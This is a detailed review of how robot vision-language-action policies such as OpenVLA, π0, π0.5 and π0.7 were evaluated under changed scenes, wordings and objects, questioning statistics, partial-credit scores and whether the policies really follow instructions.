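Two side experiments suggest that choosing the right object depends heavily on the starting vision-language model. During development, the team fine-tuned two such models, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, on BridgeData V2. The models did about equally well when only one object was in view, but LLaVA was 35 percentage points better on five grounding tasks, a difference that a benchmark with a single object in each scene would not have shown.

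The other experiment removed all robot data except BridgeData V2. OpenVLA's average over eight tasks fell from 76% to 46%, but its score on the only grounding task went from 7.5 to 8 over ten rollouts. The extra robot data evidently helped more with carrying out the task than with finding its target, though ten rollouts of one task are weak evidence.

### Four source tasks and 55 changes

Gao and colleagues object that rebuilding a scene can introduce unintended changes. The OpenVLA team could only approximate the original robot and camera positions, and its lighting, background and objects also differed from the originals. A test meant to change only the plate may therefore also change things like the lighting and camera position.

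To fix this, they recorded new demonstrations at their own copy of the sink, ten each for "put carrot on plate" and "put knife on plate", and 50 each for "flip pot upright" and "put plate in sink". They then co-fine-tuned each policy on these demonstrations and BridgeData V2. During testing, they compared the live camera image with the recorded ones and adjusted the scene when they differed. In each test, they changed one thing, such as the camera position or the verb in the instruction. They digitally recolored the sink in the images to make it red, and raised the robot to simulate a lower work surface.

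The retest covered three policies: OpenVLA, a 1-billion-parameter relative called MiniVLA, and a third-party reimplementation of π0. The only robot data all three had previously been trained on was BridgeData V2. Each policy was tested five times in each of 59 conditions, for a total of 885 trials. The 55 changes cover 13 of ★-Gen's 22 axes. The success totals below are sums of the published trial counts.

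| What changed | Trials per policy | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 | All three, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source tasks) | 20 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 85 |
| *Visual:* distractors or sink color | 40 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 58 |
| Plate color | 15 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 69 |
| Camera position | 20 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| *Semantic:* object described by color | 20 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Different verb | 20 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 47 |
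| Object described by location | 20 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Common knowledge or a typo | 20 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| *Visual and behavioral:* object position | 40 | 19 | 22 | 22 | 53 |
| Surface height | 20 | 13 | 7 | 17 | 62 |
| Object size or shape | 20 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| *Semantic and behavioral:* new destination | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| New action | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| *All three:* new object | 20 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 18 |

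The carrot and knife tasks share one starting scene, and the pot and plate tasks share another. Gao and colleagues arranged this so that a policy could not choose the task from the image alone. A policy that simply looked up a memorized behavior for each scene would succeed in at most 10 of the 20 source-task trials, and all three policies did better. However, a policy that looked up a behavior for each instruction could still succeed in all 20.

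### Familiar actions in unfamiliar words

The weakest broad result is on semantic changes, where the policies succeeded in 62 of 240 trials. Each of these tests requires a movement that the policy was just trained on, in the same scene, with only the wording of the instruction changed. Gao and colleagues find this result surprising because the policies are built on language models, and suggest that better language labels in robot datasets might help more than better language models.

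Results differed sharply between tasks, which the average doesn't show. With a different verb ("lift carrot and place on plate"), the policies succeeded in 25 of 30 carrot and knife trials but only 3 of 30 pot and plate trials. In the most extreme case, "put plate in sink" worked in 11 of 15 trials, but its four rewordings failed in all 60 trials. The policies could often still do the task when the sink or plate changed color, so the wording must have caused the failures.

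The plate task is also the furthest from BridgeData V2. Before it was fine-tuned on demonstrations from this sink, the released OpenVLA model made only meaningless movements when given this task. The policies therefore probably learned the task almost entirely from 50 demonstrations with a single fixed instruction, and tied the movement to that instruction. The pot task fits this explanation less well, since BridgeData V2 contains "flip pot upright" at this sink, though "lift pot upright and place in sink" is arguably a different task.

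One rewording of the plate instruction, meant to test a typo, should not count. The published wording is "put plait on plate", which doesn't mention the sink. If the policies received that wording, their 15 failures are not evidence about spelling. Trials with the misspelled "put knif on plate" succeeded 9 times out of 15.

Gao and colleagues report how often the policies succeeded but not what the arm did when they failed, which would help explain these failures. When the instruction described objects by color, the policies put the orange object (the carrot) on the plate in 8 of 15 trials and the gray and green object (the knife) in none. A policy that used the instruction to look up a demonstrated task could produce this pattern, because both instructions have the form "put the … object on the plate" and might retrieve the same task. A policy that tried to find the object but misunderstood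 the colors could too. Neither explanation easily accounts for "put the pink object in the sink", which also failed in every trial although the closest practiced instruction for that scene is the right one.

### Changes in appearance and changes in movement

Gao and colleagues conclude that changes in appearance are mostly easier than changes that require new behavior, and they recommend that researchers give the visual axes less priority. Camera changes are the exception. Without the camera tests, the three policies together succeeded in 61% of visual trials and 48% of the trials that changed both image and behavior. With the camera tests, the visual figure is also 48%. Whether visual changes are easier also depends on which axes are compared. A lower work surface was about as easy as a new sink color, but a baby carrot or a thinner pot was much harder.

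Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image but not which arm movement is correct. The policies had probably learned to map positions in one camera's image to arm movements, and that mapping no longer held. Because they performed badly with a moved camera, the worry about rebuilt scenes is more serious. If someone reconstructs a kitchen from photographs and places the camera slightly wrong, every test there also includes a small camera change.

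The position tests include some of the benchmark's best evidence of grounding. In one, the carrot started in the sink instead of on the counter, and the instruction stayed the same. The policies put it on the plate in 13 of 15 trials, compared with 12 of 15 from its usual place. Either kind of lookup would have sent the arm to the counter. But the same policies succeeded in only 3 of 15 trials when the pot moved to the left, and in 2 of 15 when the plate lay flat on the counter. They could therefore follow an object to a new place only for some objects and positions.

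New goals gave a similar result. "Put carrot in sink" succeeded in 13 of 15 trials, although the policies had practiced putting the carrot on the plate. The original demonstrations at this sink include moving a cup from the counter into it, so the policies had seen a suitable movement with another object. In 15 trials each, "put plate on counter" never succeeded, "rotate knife clockwise" succeeded once, and "move pot to the left side of the sink" succeeded twice. As with RT-2, the policies could redirect a familiar movement when the instruction changed, but they seldom produced a new one.

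### What more data and larger models changed

To find out what helps generalization, Gao and colleagues compared variants of the models on the carrot and knife tasks. They used paired t-tests, matching two variants' results condition by condition, with eight conditions in each category. An earlier version of their paper, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), reports 390 additional trials for these comparisons.

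The published trial counts do not support their most prominent claim, that more robot data raised success on visual-plus-behavioral changes from 0.22 to 0.48 (p = 0.028). OpenVLA trained on the large Open X-Embodiment mixture succeeded in 9 of 40 such trials before it was also trained on ten demonstrations per task at the test sink, and in 19 of 40 afterward. Those are the two reported means, and the paired test on them gives the reported t statistic of 2.76, so the significant result measures the effect of the added demonstrations. With the same demonstrations, the version otherwise trained only on BridgeData V2 succeeded in 17 of 40. The effect of more robot data is therefore a rise from 17 to 19, which could easily be chance.

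More robot data helped with visual changes, where success rose from 12 to 21 of 40 (p < 0.01 on the same paired test). With camera changes, both versions failed every time.

A larger language model did not improve success under semantic changes by a statistically significant amount. Gao and colleagues compared OpenVLA, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, with a version of MiniVLA that differs mainly in having a language model of 0.5 billion. MiniVLA succeeded in 7 of 40 trials and OpenVLA in 15 (p = 0.104). OpenVLA succeeded about twice as often, so this is hardly evidence that size is irrelevant, but eight conditions are too few to tell. The two language models also come from different families, so size is not the only difference between them.

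Two other modifications improved success on visual changes by margins just significant at the 0.05 level. Adding general question-answering about images to the training raised success on visual changes from 0.30 to 0.45 (p = 0.048), but on semantic changes only from 0.38 to 0.42 (p = 0.63). Encoding several future actions together, instead of one at a time, raised MiniVLA's success on visual changes from 0.38 to 0.62 (p = 0.049). This benefit probably came from training, because in these tests MiniVLA executed only the first action of each sequence before predicting again. The earlier version of the paper suggests instead that encoding actions together helps a policy commit to a sequence of them.

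The paper reports five such tests. A standard correction for five comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.01, and none of the reported p-values is that small.

### How far to trust the retest

Training on demonstrations from the test sink makes it clear what counts as a change, but the test then measures something different. OpenVLA's evaluation tested the model in a kitchen from which it had no demonstrations, while BridgeV2-★ measures how far a policy can depart from what it has just been trained to do at the sink. With the Open X-Embodiment mixture, OpenVLA succeeded in 34 of 120 changed carrot and knife trials without the sink demonstrations and in 62 of 120 with them.

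This may also explain why the two teams' results on robot data differ. In the developers' tests, which used no local demonstrations, the larger mixture added 30 percentage points, much of it on tasks that required reaching for an object. A policy already trained on demonstrations of that reach at the same sink benefits less from other robots' data.

The problem of rebuilt scenes also affected the retest to some extent. Gao and colleagues adjusted their sink until the released OpenVLA model worked reasonably well on the carrot and knife tasks. This was sensible, since nobody can learn about generalization from a scene in which every policy fails. But it means the sink isn't a neutral sample, and success rates there are likely to be higher than at a sink nobody has adjusted.

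The comparison between policies is less controlled than the comparison between conditions. π0 did best overall, with 122 successes in 275 trials under changed conditions, against 96 for MiniVLA and 93 for OpenVLA. Gao and colleagues suggest that its vision-language model or its way of producing actions may explain the lead. But π0 was also the only policy whose earlier training included randomly cropped and recolored images, which directly prepared it for some of the visual tests. It was also co-fine-tuned for 80,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for OpenVLA.

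Small samples limit what can be concluded about any single axis. Three successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even with 20 trials per policy, a difference between 10 and 16 successes has a p-value of about 0.10. Trials of the same condition also tend to turn out alike, so 20 trials contain less information than 20 independent ones would. For example, all five of π0's successes with a moved camera came from the knife task, and it failed every trial in the other three camera tests. A different choice of four conditions could have given a very different score.

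As evidence for the taxonomy's categories, Gao and colleagues report that policies good at one visual axis tend to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.84, while the semantic axes are uncorrelated (−0.07). The same caution applies here, because these correlations come from only three policies. The semantic result is still believable, since understanding "gray and green" and handling a new verb are plainly different abilities.

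### A two-armed robot

Gao and colleagues also applied the taxonomy to ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, in 390 trials. The 17 source tasks are longer and more delicate than those at the sink and include folding a dress and tightening the cap of a water bottle. The 68 changes cover seven axes. The three policies were a diffusion policy trained on many tasks, another reimplementation of π0, and Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary VLA from Google DeepMind.

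The Google model consistently did best, and it could follow instructions translated into another language, where the other two failed almost completely. But translation does not change the required movement, so a good lookup from instructions to movements would also pass that test. The test conditions came from Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini Robotics models, and several Google DeepMind employees co-wrote the paper. The scores give credit for partial progress through a task, so they cannot be compared with the success rates at the sink. Each of the three policies had an average of about one and a half trials per condition across 85 conditions.

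## π0 and π0.5 in homes they were not trained in

A new home changes almost everything a robot's cameras see, far more than a rebuilt sink does. Black and colleagues state that researchers had tested earlier VLAs, including their own π0, in settings close to the training data. In April 2025, their company, Physical Intelligence, tested π0.5 in homes where no training demonstrations had been recorded, and the robot put away dishes and laundry. The tests show that a VLA can cope with an unfamiliar place. They are weaker evidence that it follows instructions, because dirty dishes beside a kitchen sink make the task fairly obvious.

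### What π0.5 added to π0

π0.5 keeps π0's combination of a vision-language model and an action expert, and mainly changes the training data. The test robots have two arms on a wheeled base. The team had about 400 hours of demonstrations from such robots, recorded in about 100 homes. According to Black and colleagues, these make up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest come from fixed arms in many other homes, from laboratory robots of various kinds, and from web images with captions, questions and object locations. Some examples also teach the model to choose the next step of a long task.

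For those examples, people labeled the stages of long demonstrations, so that the model could learn to turn "clean the bedroom" into "pick up the pillow". Experts also coached a robot through chores with one short command after another, and the model learned to produce similar commands. At run time, π0.5 first writes a subtask, ℓ̂, and then acts on it:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

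The first factor on the right does not include the user's instruction ℓ, so the instruction can influence the arm only through the subtask. This allows two kinds of error. The model might ignore the instruction and generate a subtask that is usual in such a room, then carry it out correctly. Or it might generate the right subtask but reach for the wrong object. The published scores do not distinguish between these errors.

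Black and colleagues compared seven versions of this process. The full model did best, ahead of a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. A person surely understands "put the dishes in the sink", so misunderstanding the request probably did not limit the scores. The second-best version had trained on subtasks but wrote none at run time, which means much of the benefit comes from the training. A version trained without subtask examples did significantly worse. The worst version used GPT-4, an older general-purpose language model, to pick subtasks from a list.

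### Four chores in new rooms

The final test took place in three real homes. The robots put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, and each result is the average of ten trials. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. To compare policies, the team used mock kitchens and bedrooms and added a fourth chore, making a bed. Each policy normally had 40 trials, ten per chore, and the team alternated between policies so that changes in the rooms would affect all of them.

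The chores themselves were in the training data. Only the rooms, the objects and their arrangement were new.

| Chore | One point for each of these | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in sink | Each of four dishes picked up; each placed in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | Item picked up; drawer opened; item put in; drawer closed with the item inside | 4 |
| Laundry in basket | Clothing picked up; placed in or on the basket; fully inside | 3 |
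| Make the bed | Blanket over the sheets; each of two pillows at the head; blanket very neat; pillows very neat | 5 |

The team reports the percentage of points earned, which may not show how often the robot finished the task. An average of 87.5% with the dishes could mean that seven trials in eight were perfect and the eighth scored nothing, or that the robot dropped one dish in every trial and never finished.

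Partial credit could also hide wrong-object errors, because the rubric has no deduction for them. A robot that put all four dishes in the sink and then added a phone would still get full marks. But the robot has few chances to choose the wrong object in these chores. All four dishes belong in the sink, in any order, and the laundry task starts with one piece of clothing on the floor. The published descriptions mention no distractors for any of the four chores.

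A policy that ignored the instruction and did the obvious chore could therefore score well. It could not succeed by replaying a motion from one known room, because the sink, counter and dishes are all in new places. But a scene-keyed lookup could use a broad key, such as "dishes beside a sink" or "unmade bed", and rely on camera feedback to guide the arms. The same trials with a blank instruction would have shown how much of the score such a policy could achieve, but Black and colleagues report no such trials.

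### More homes in the training data

To measure how much the variety of homes matters, the team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so any improvement came from variety, not quantity. To save computing power, the team used the mobile-robot data only in the second training stage. Average performance on the four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

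A control model trained on data from the test rooms as well as all the other data sources scored about the same as the version with data from 104 other locations. For these chores, then, data from about a hundred other homes nearly made up for having none from the test rooms. However, the comparison is imprecise with 40 trials per policy. If scores varied between trials with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two policies would have a standard error of about 7 points, and a true gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

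Two more models were trained only on mobile-robot data, one from the test rooms and the other from the 104 locations. Both did significantly worse than the models trained on the full mixture. Even with demonstrations from the test rooms, the robot evidently needed skills that it could learn from other robots and other tasks.

A second test, in which the robot had to choose between objects, gives better evidence that the policy uses the instruction than the improvement with more homes does. A policy that ignored the instruction and picked its actions by the general type of scene would also improve as it saw more sinks and beds.

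### One object out of five

In this test, the team put five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to move one into a drawer or sink. The familiar categories included tongs, scissors, cups and cutting boards, though the individual items were new. The unfamiliar categories were funnels, pill bottles, grill lighters, ordinary lighters and safety goggles. Black and colleagues state that none of these five appeared in the training set, although the web data very likely included pictures of some of them.

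The team recorded how often the robot chose the named object and how often it also put the object in the right place. Both rates rose steadily with the number of training locations, and rose faster for familiar objects. The announcement of π0.5 gives exact rates for the full model and for versions trained without one of the data sources:

| Rate, % | Familiar: chosen | Familiar: finished | Unfamiliar: chosen | Unfamiliar: finished |
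|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory robot data | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No fixed arms in other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Choosing at random would be correct in 20% of trials. By the same calculation as for RT-2, a policy would need to identify the right object in about 93% of trials, guessing in the rest, to choose correctly in 94%. This result is much stronger evidence of instruction following than the chores provide. An instruction-keyed lookup does not explain it well, because no demonstration shows a robot putting safety goggles in a drawer.

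The team always placed the named object farther away than the other four, so that a robot that grabbed the nearest object would fail. But the arrangement then changed with the instruction, and a policy that always took the farthest object would have scored 100% while ignoring the instruction. Ordinary household demonstrations seem unlikely to teach that habit, but leaving the objects in place and asking for each one in turn would have ruled it out. All the objects in a scene also had the same destination, so the test doesn't show whether the robot understood where to put them.

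The familiar rates average a drawer task and a sink task, while the unfamiliar rates come from a drawer task only, so they do not show that π0.5 handles unfamiliar objects better than familiar ones. The announcement also describes the familiar condition as complete cleaning chores, but the paper describes it as a five-object test. For both reasons, comparisons within a column are safer.

Removing web data didn't change how often the model chose the right familiar object, but it lowered the rate for unfamiliar objects from 94% to 80%. This fits the RT-2 results, in which web data mainly helped the model recognize what words refer to. Removing the data from fixed arms in other homes lowered the rate for unfamiliar objects much further, to 33%, which is not far above chance, though the model still finished the task nearly every time it chose correctly. Removing the laboratory data did more damage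 to how the model handled objects. It chose the right unfamiliar object in 67% of trials but finished the task in only 49%.

Removing web data made no statistically significant difference in the four chores, so a team that had tested only those might have concluded that web data were useless.

π0.5 chose the named object much more often than π0, but only slightly more often than a version of π0 that also trained on actions written as tokens. That version had no web or subtask data in its robot training, so much of π0.5's gain over π0 in following instructions seems to come from the way the model learned actions.

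These results apply to π0.5 trained on data from many homes. Simulation studies often fine-tune it on far narrower data, such as LIBERO, which may make it worse at following instructions.

### π0 in a Pennsylvania kitchen

Physical Intelligence ran all of those tests itself. The best-known outside trial tested an earlier model on a different robot. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, reports more than 300 trials of π0-FAST-DROID in a kitchen, with no calibration or training for the new workspace. This downloadable version of π0 outputs action tokens and was fine-tuned on DROID, a public dataset from a single-armed robot.

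The group improvised tasks, moved cameras and looked for hard cases. They call this a "vibe check" and warn that it is not a rigorous benchmark. The robot made 42.3% progress through a task on average, but it completed a much smaller share of tasks.

| Type of task | Progress, % | Finished, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 38.4 | 24 |
| Pouring | 52.3 | 24 |
| Drawers, doors and lids | 37.8 | 28.5 |
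| Folding paper and cloth | 47.0 | 19.4 |
| Standard household objects | 53.5 | 24 |
| Working with a person | 53.5 | 24 |
| Coffee machines | 8.0 | not given |

The figures for household objects and for working with a person are identical, which may be a copying error. The table still shows that partial credit can make a policy look much better than its completion rate does. In pouring tasks, the robot got through about half the steps on average but finished the task only a quarter of the time.

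In some failures, the robot clearly chose the wrong object. When told to pour water into the pot, it tended to pick up the pot instead of the water bottle, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. A scorer giving credit for grasping and lifting would have to decide whether grasping the pot counted.

Small changes in wording had large effects. With a toy toilet, "close the toilet" never worked, while "close the white lid of the toilet" always did. "Place the can into the red tray" succeeded in 58.3% of trials and "place the can into the tray" in none, though the group also varied the trays and positions in these tests, so wording may not explain the whole difference. In the retest of OpenVLA, replacing an object's name with its color had usually hurt performance. Here, the color was added to the name, and it may have helped the policy find an object whose name it did not recognize. That would be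 a limited form of grounding, but matching the longer phrase to a familiar instruction would give the same result.

In the folding tasks, the policy sometimes seemed to follow a fixed routine. When told to "fold up the newspaper", the robot always tried to fold it from left to right and made 62% progress. When told to fold it from right to left, it made no progress. However, it made 80% progress when told to fold a T-shirt from right to left.

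When the group typed a long string of random letters as the instruction, the robot picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in the DROID data. It kept reaching for blocks when the instruction was "xxx". GRASP Lab concluded that the policy defaults to objects familiar from training when it has no usable instruction. Such a policy could appear to follow instructions in any test that happened to ask for a pen.

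The robot did not always stop after completing a task. In one baseline test, it put the right pink object in the bowl every time and then explored other objects. In other trials, it returned to its starting position and stopped. The group attributes such sequences to patterns in the demonstrations and cautions against treating them as signs that the policy understands the task.

Freezing was one of the most common failures. The robot would grasp a drawer handle and then stay still. The group attributes this to the training data, where the robot is idle in most images that show a hand on a handle, and to the policy's lack of memory of its previous actions. Other freezes occurred because the software outputs no motion when it cannot decode the policy's output. A success rate does not show whether a stalled robot misunderstood the instruction, copied a pause from the training data or hit a software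 error.

The policy also misjudged height. It held a bottle too low while carrying it toward a bowl and pushed the bowl along, and telling it to lift the bottle higher did not help. It could grasp transparent and camouflaged objects, and it usually ignored people moving in the background. But it depended heavily on the wrist camera. In four trials per condition, it succeeded four times with both cameras clear, twice when the group covered the side camera partway through, and never with the wrist camera covered.

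Results were worse on RoboLab, a benchmark run by NVIDIA. π0-FAST succeeded in 6% to 23% of attempts across three sets of results, and the original π0 in 0.5% to 6%. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, which compares policies in the real world, but similar rankings don't mean that success rates would be equally low on real robots.

Companies have adapted these models to the job before relying on them. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), from Siemens, describes repeated rounds of fine-tuning π0.5 for one task, inserting a transparent bag of accessories into a package. The study is useful engineering evidence, but it does not test π0.5 in an unfamiliar place.

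### Newer models

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that success rates in more than 200 laboratory tasks were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. It also reports that a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories.

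Neither figure separately measures performance with unseen objects, places or instructions. The factory result comes from one task, for which the models had several weeks of additional training. The head of the robot's manufacturer said performance fell very little when the robot moved to the factory, which suggests the policy tolerated a change of place. Google DeepMind states on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page that the models can complete tasks they haven't trained on, but gives no scores there.

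An earlier model has more informative results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports average progress scores of 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 with visual changes, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 with new tasks and 0.54 when the required actions changed. As in the retest of OpenVLA, new movements reduced performance much more than new appearances did. These are again partial-credit scores, so they do not show how often the robot chose the wrong object.

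Physical Intelligence has published more detail about π0.7, released in April 2026. This was still the newest numbered model on the company's list in October, when it let customers use and fine-tune its latest models on their own robots. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can follow varied instructions in unseen environments. The team tested it on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, and it followed significantly more of the instructions than π0.5 did.

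The most revealing tests reversed chores from the training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin. The team told the robot to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. A policy that did what was sensible for the scene, regardless of the instruction, would fail both tests.

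π0.5 struggled with these reversed tasks. Its success in new homes therefore does not mean that it would have obeyed an instruction that went against the habits of those homes. π0.7 did much better, but for the microwave task it needed help from a second network, which turns the instruction into a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture gives the policy a more explicit target than the words do. In that task, the second network seems to do much of the work of interpreting the instruction, so the success belongs to the combination.

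Varied training data mattered for π0.7, as the number of homes had for π0.5. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%. The team says success rates are often between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to know what counts as unseen in such a large dataset. In one test, a robot used an air fryer, a task for which the company had deliberately collected no demonstrations. After a long search, the team found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from DROID. None of these looked much like what the robot did in the test. When told only to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made several false starts and completed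 part of the task. It did much better when a person decided each step and gave it the instructions one at a time, though the robot still had to find the handle and the potato.

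## LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change to familiar simulated tasks

In a real kitchen it is hard to change one thing and keep everything else the same, and testers can run only a few trials per condition. A simulator can move the camera or repaint the table thousands of times while the rest of the scene stays fixed. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark applies seven kinds of change to the tasks of LIBERO, where several VLAs now succeed about 97% of the time. Its best-known results are the large drops in success rate when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. Two smaller experiments, in which researchers deleted the instruction or asked for a different object, are more informative about how VLAs use instructions.

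### Forty practiced tasks

Most VLA papers use 40 of LIBERO's 130 tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot puts a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location, such as next to a cookie box. In the Object suite, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal tasks share one scene but have different goals, such as pushing the plate to the front of the stove. The Long suite has tasks with several steps.

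The standard test, described in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), runs each of these tasks from 50 start states, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. The tasks, objects and instructions are the same as in the demonstrations, and only the starting positions shift slightly. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls LIBERO an in-distribution test. A score of 97% shows that a policy can reliably repeat what it has practiced. The lookup policy of Grachev and colleagues showed that a policy can score high without finding the named object.

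### What LIBERO-Plus changes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied the following:

| Change | What varies |
|---|---|
| Camera | The third-person camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turns by 2° to 10° |
| Robot start | The arm's joint angles, by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians) |
| Language | The wording of the instruction |
| Light | Color, direction, highlights and shadows |
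| Background | The textures of walls, floor and table |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the images |
| Layout | Extra objects from a pool of 416, or a new position and orientation for the target |

A language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant conversation, replacing object names with descriptions, or making the required reasoning more complex. In one rewording of the plate task, the plate becomes a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove becomes an area for adjusting cooking heat.

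As Xu and colleagues point out, none of the seven changes alters the task. Most are clearly nuisance perturbations. A new starting pose changes the arm's path but not where it must end up. Only moving the target can create a counterfactual test, and only if it moves far enough that the reach learned in training would miss it.

### Ten checkpoints

Five of the ten checkpoints are OpenVLA and its variants. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that predicts several continuous actions at once and also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. OFT_w lacks the wrist camera, OFT_m is a single model for all four suites, and RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT. The other five are π0, its token-based variant π0-fast, the 3-billion-parameter Nora, WorldVLA, and UniVLA. WorldVLA also learns to predict future images, and UniVLA plans using a learned encoding of actions.

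| Success rate, % | Original | Camera | Robot start | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OFT_w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OFT_m | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
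| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

On average, success falls by 62 points when the camera changes and by 60 when the starting pose changes. It falls by 40 points for noise, about 30 each for layout and light, 25 for language and 23 for background.

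This ranking depends partly on how large the testers made each change. Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations as modest, but a camera moved 75° around the table produces a very different image. No common scale exists for comparing that with a new tablecloth or a rewritten instruction. The drops for a single kind of change are easier to interpret because every checkpoint faced the same kind of test.

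### Displaced targets and black images

Fei and colleagues report the layout results separately for added objects and displaced targets. For π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, adding objects lowered success only slightly, while displacing the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorized the targets' positions instead of learning what the targets are.

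Memorized positions would explain both results, since an arm that goes to a fixed place wouldn't be affected by a new object elsewhere. But the test also rotated the targets, which can require a different grasp, so a policy might reach for the right bottle and fail to pick it up. The success rates don't separate these errors. The published failure examples include an arm that misjudges where a moved object is and another that collides with an added object because it doesn't turn its wrist.

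Another experiment replaced camera images with black frames. With every image black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were not replaying motions without using the images. With only the third-person image black, three policies could still use the wrist camera, and they succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of rollouts. This helps explain why dim or colored light reduced success so little for some of them. Light affects the third-person image most, and the wrist camera still gives a close view of the object. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost 50 to 72 percentage points when the light changed.

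The wrist camera also helps when the third-person camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% in that test and OFT_w only 16.8%. But a second view alone is not enough, since π0 also takes several images and scored 15.8%.

### Deleted instructions and replaced goals

Rewording lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The policy understands language well enough to cope with new wordings.
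2. It picks out a few keywords and ignores the rest.
3. It hardly uses the instruction and chooses the task from what it sees.

LIBERO-Plus calls the second explanation unlikely because some rewordings replaced the keywords themselves and still did little harm. It then reports two tests meant to decide between the other two explanations.

Fei and colleagues first gave the policies a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite stayed about the same. A policy can only maintain its success without an instruction if the scene is enough to determine the right movement, or if the same behavior works in every scene in the suite. They report a significant drop only on the Long suite, which they attribute to tasks with several steps needing more guidance.

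In the second test, LIBERO-Plus changed the requested object in the Object suite and the success predicate to match. The scene stayed the same, so this was a true counterfactual test. Success fell nearly to zero, and in almost all the examined rollouts, the arm carried out the original task. For example, the robot picked up the alphabet soup when asked for butter and, in another scene, picked up the butter when asked for tomato sauce.

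This result counts against the first and second explanations. The tester had replaced the most important keyword, "soup", with "butter", so a policy that relied on keywords should have changed its behavior. The result is also better evidence than a low success rate alone, because poor grasping can't explain why the robot completed a recognizable task with the wrong object.

The test does not fully identify the rule the policy was using. The training data includes the instructions for both butter and soup. If both objects stood in the same place in their own demonstrations, the arm would go to that place for either instruction whether the policy had memorized a motion for each instruction, memorized a motion for each scene, or learned to always reach for that spot.

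Fei and colleagues say in their summary that policies ignore instructions completely, which is too strong even for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% on the original benchmark is an average over four equal suites, so it must have scored at least 88% on Goal. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. A policy that ignored it and always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time. For the same reason, it is hard to see how a blank instruction could have left performance on Goal mostly intact.

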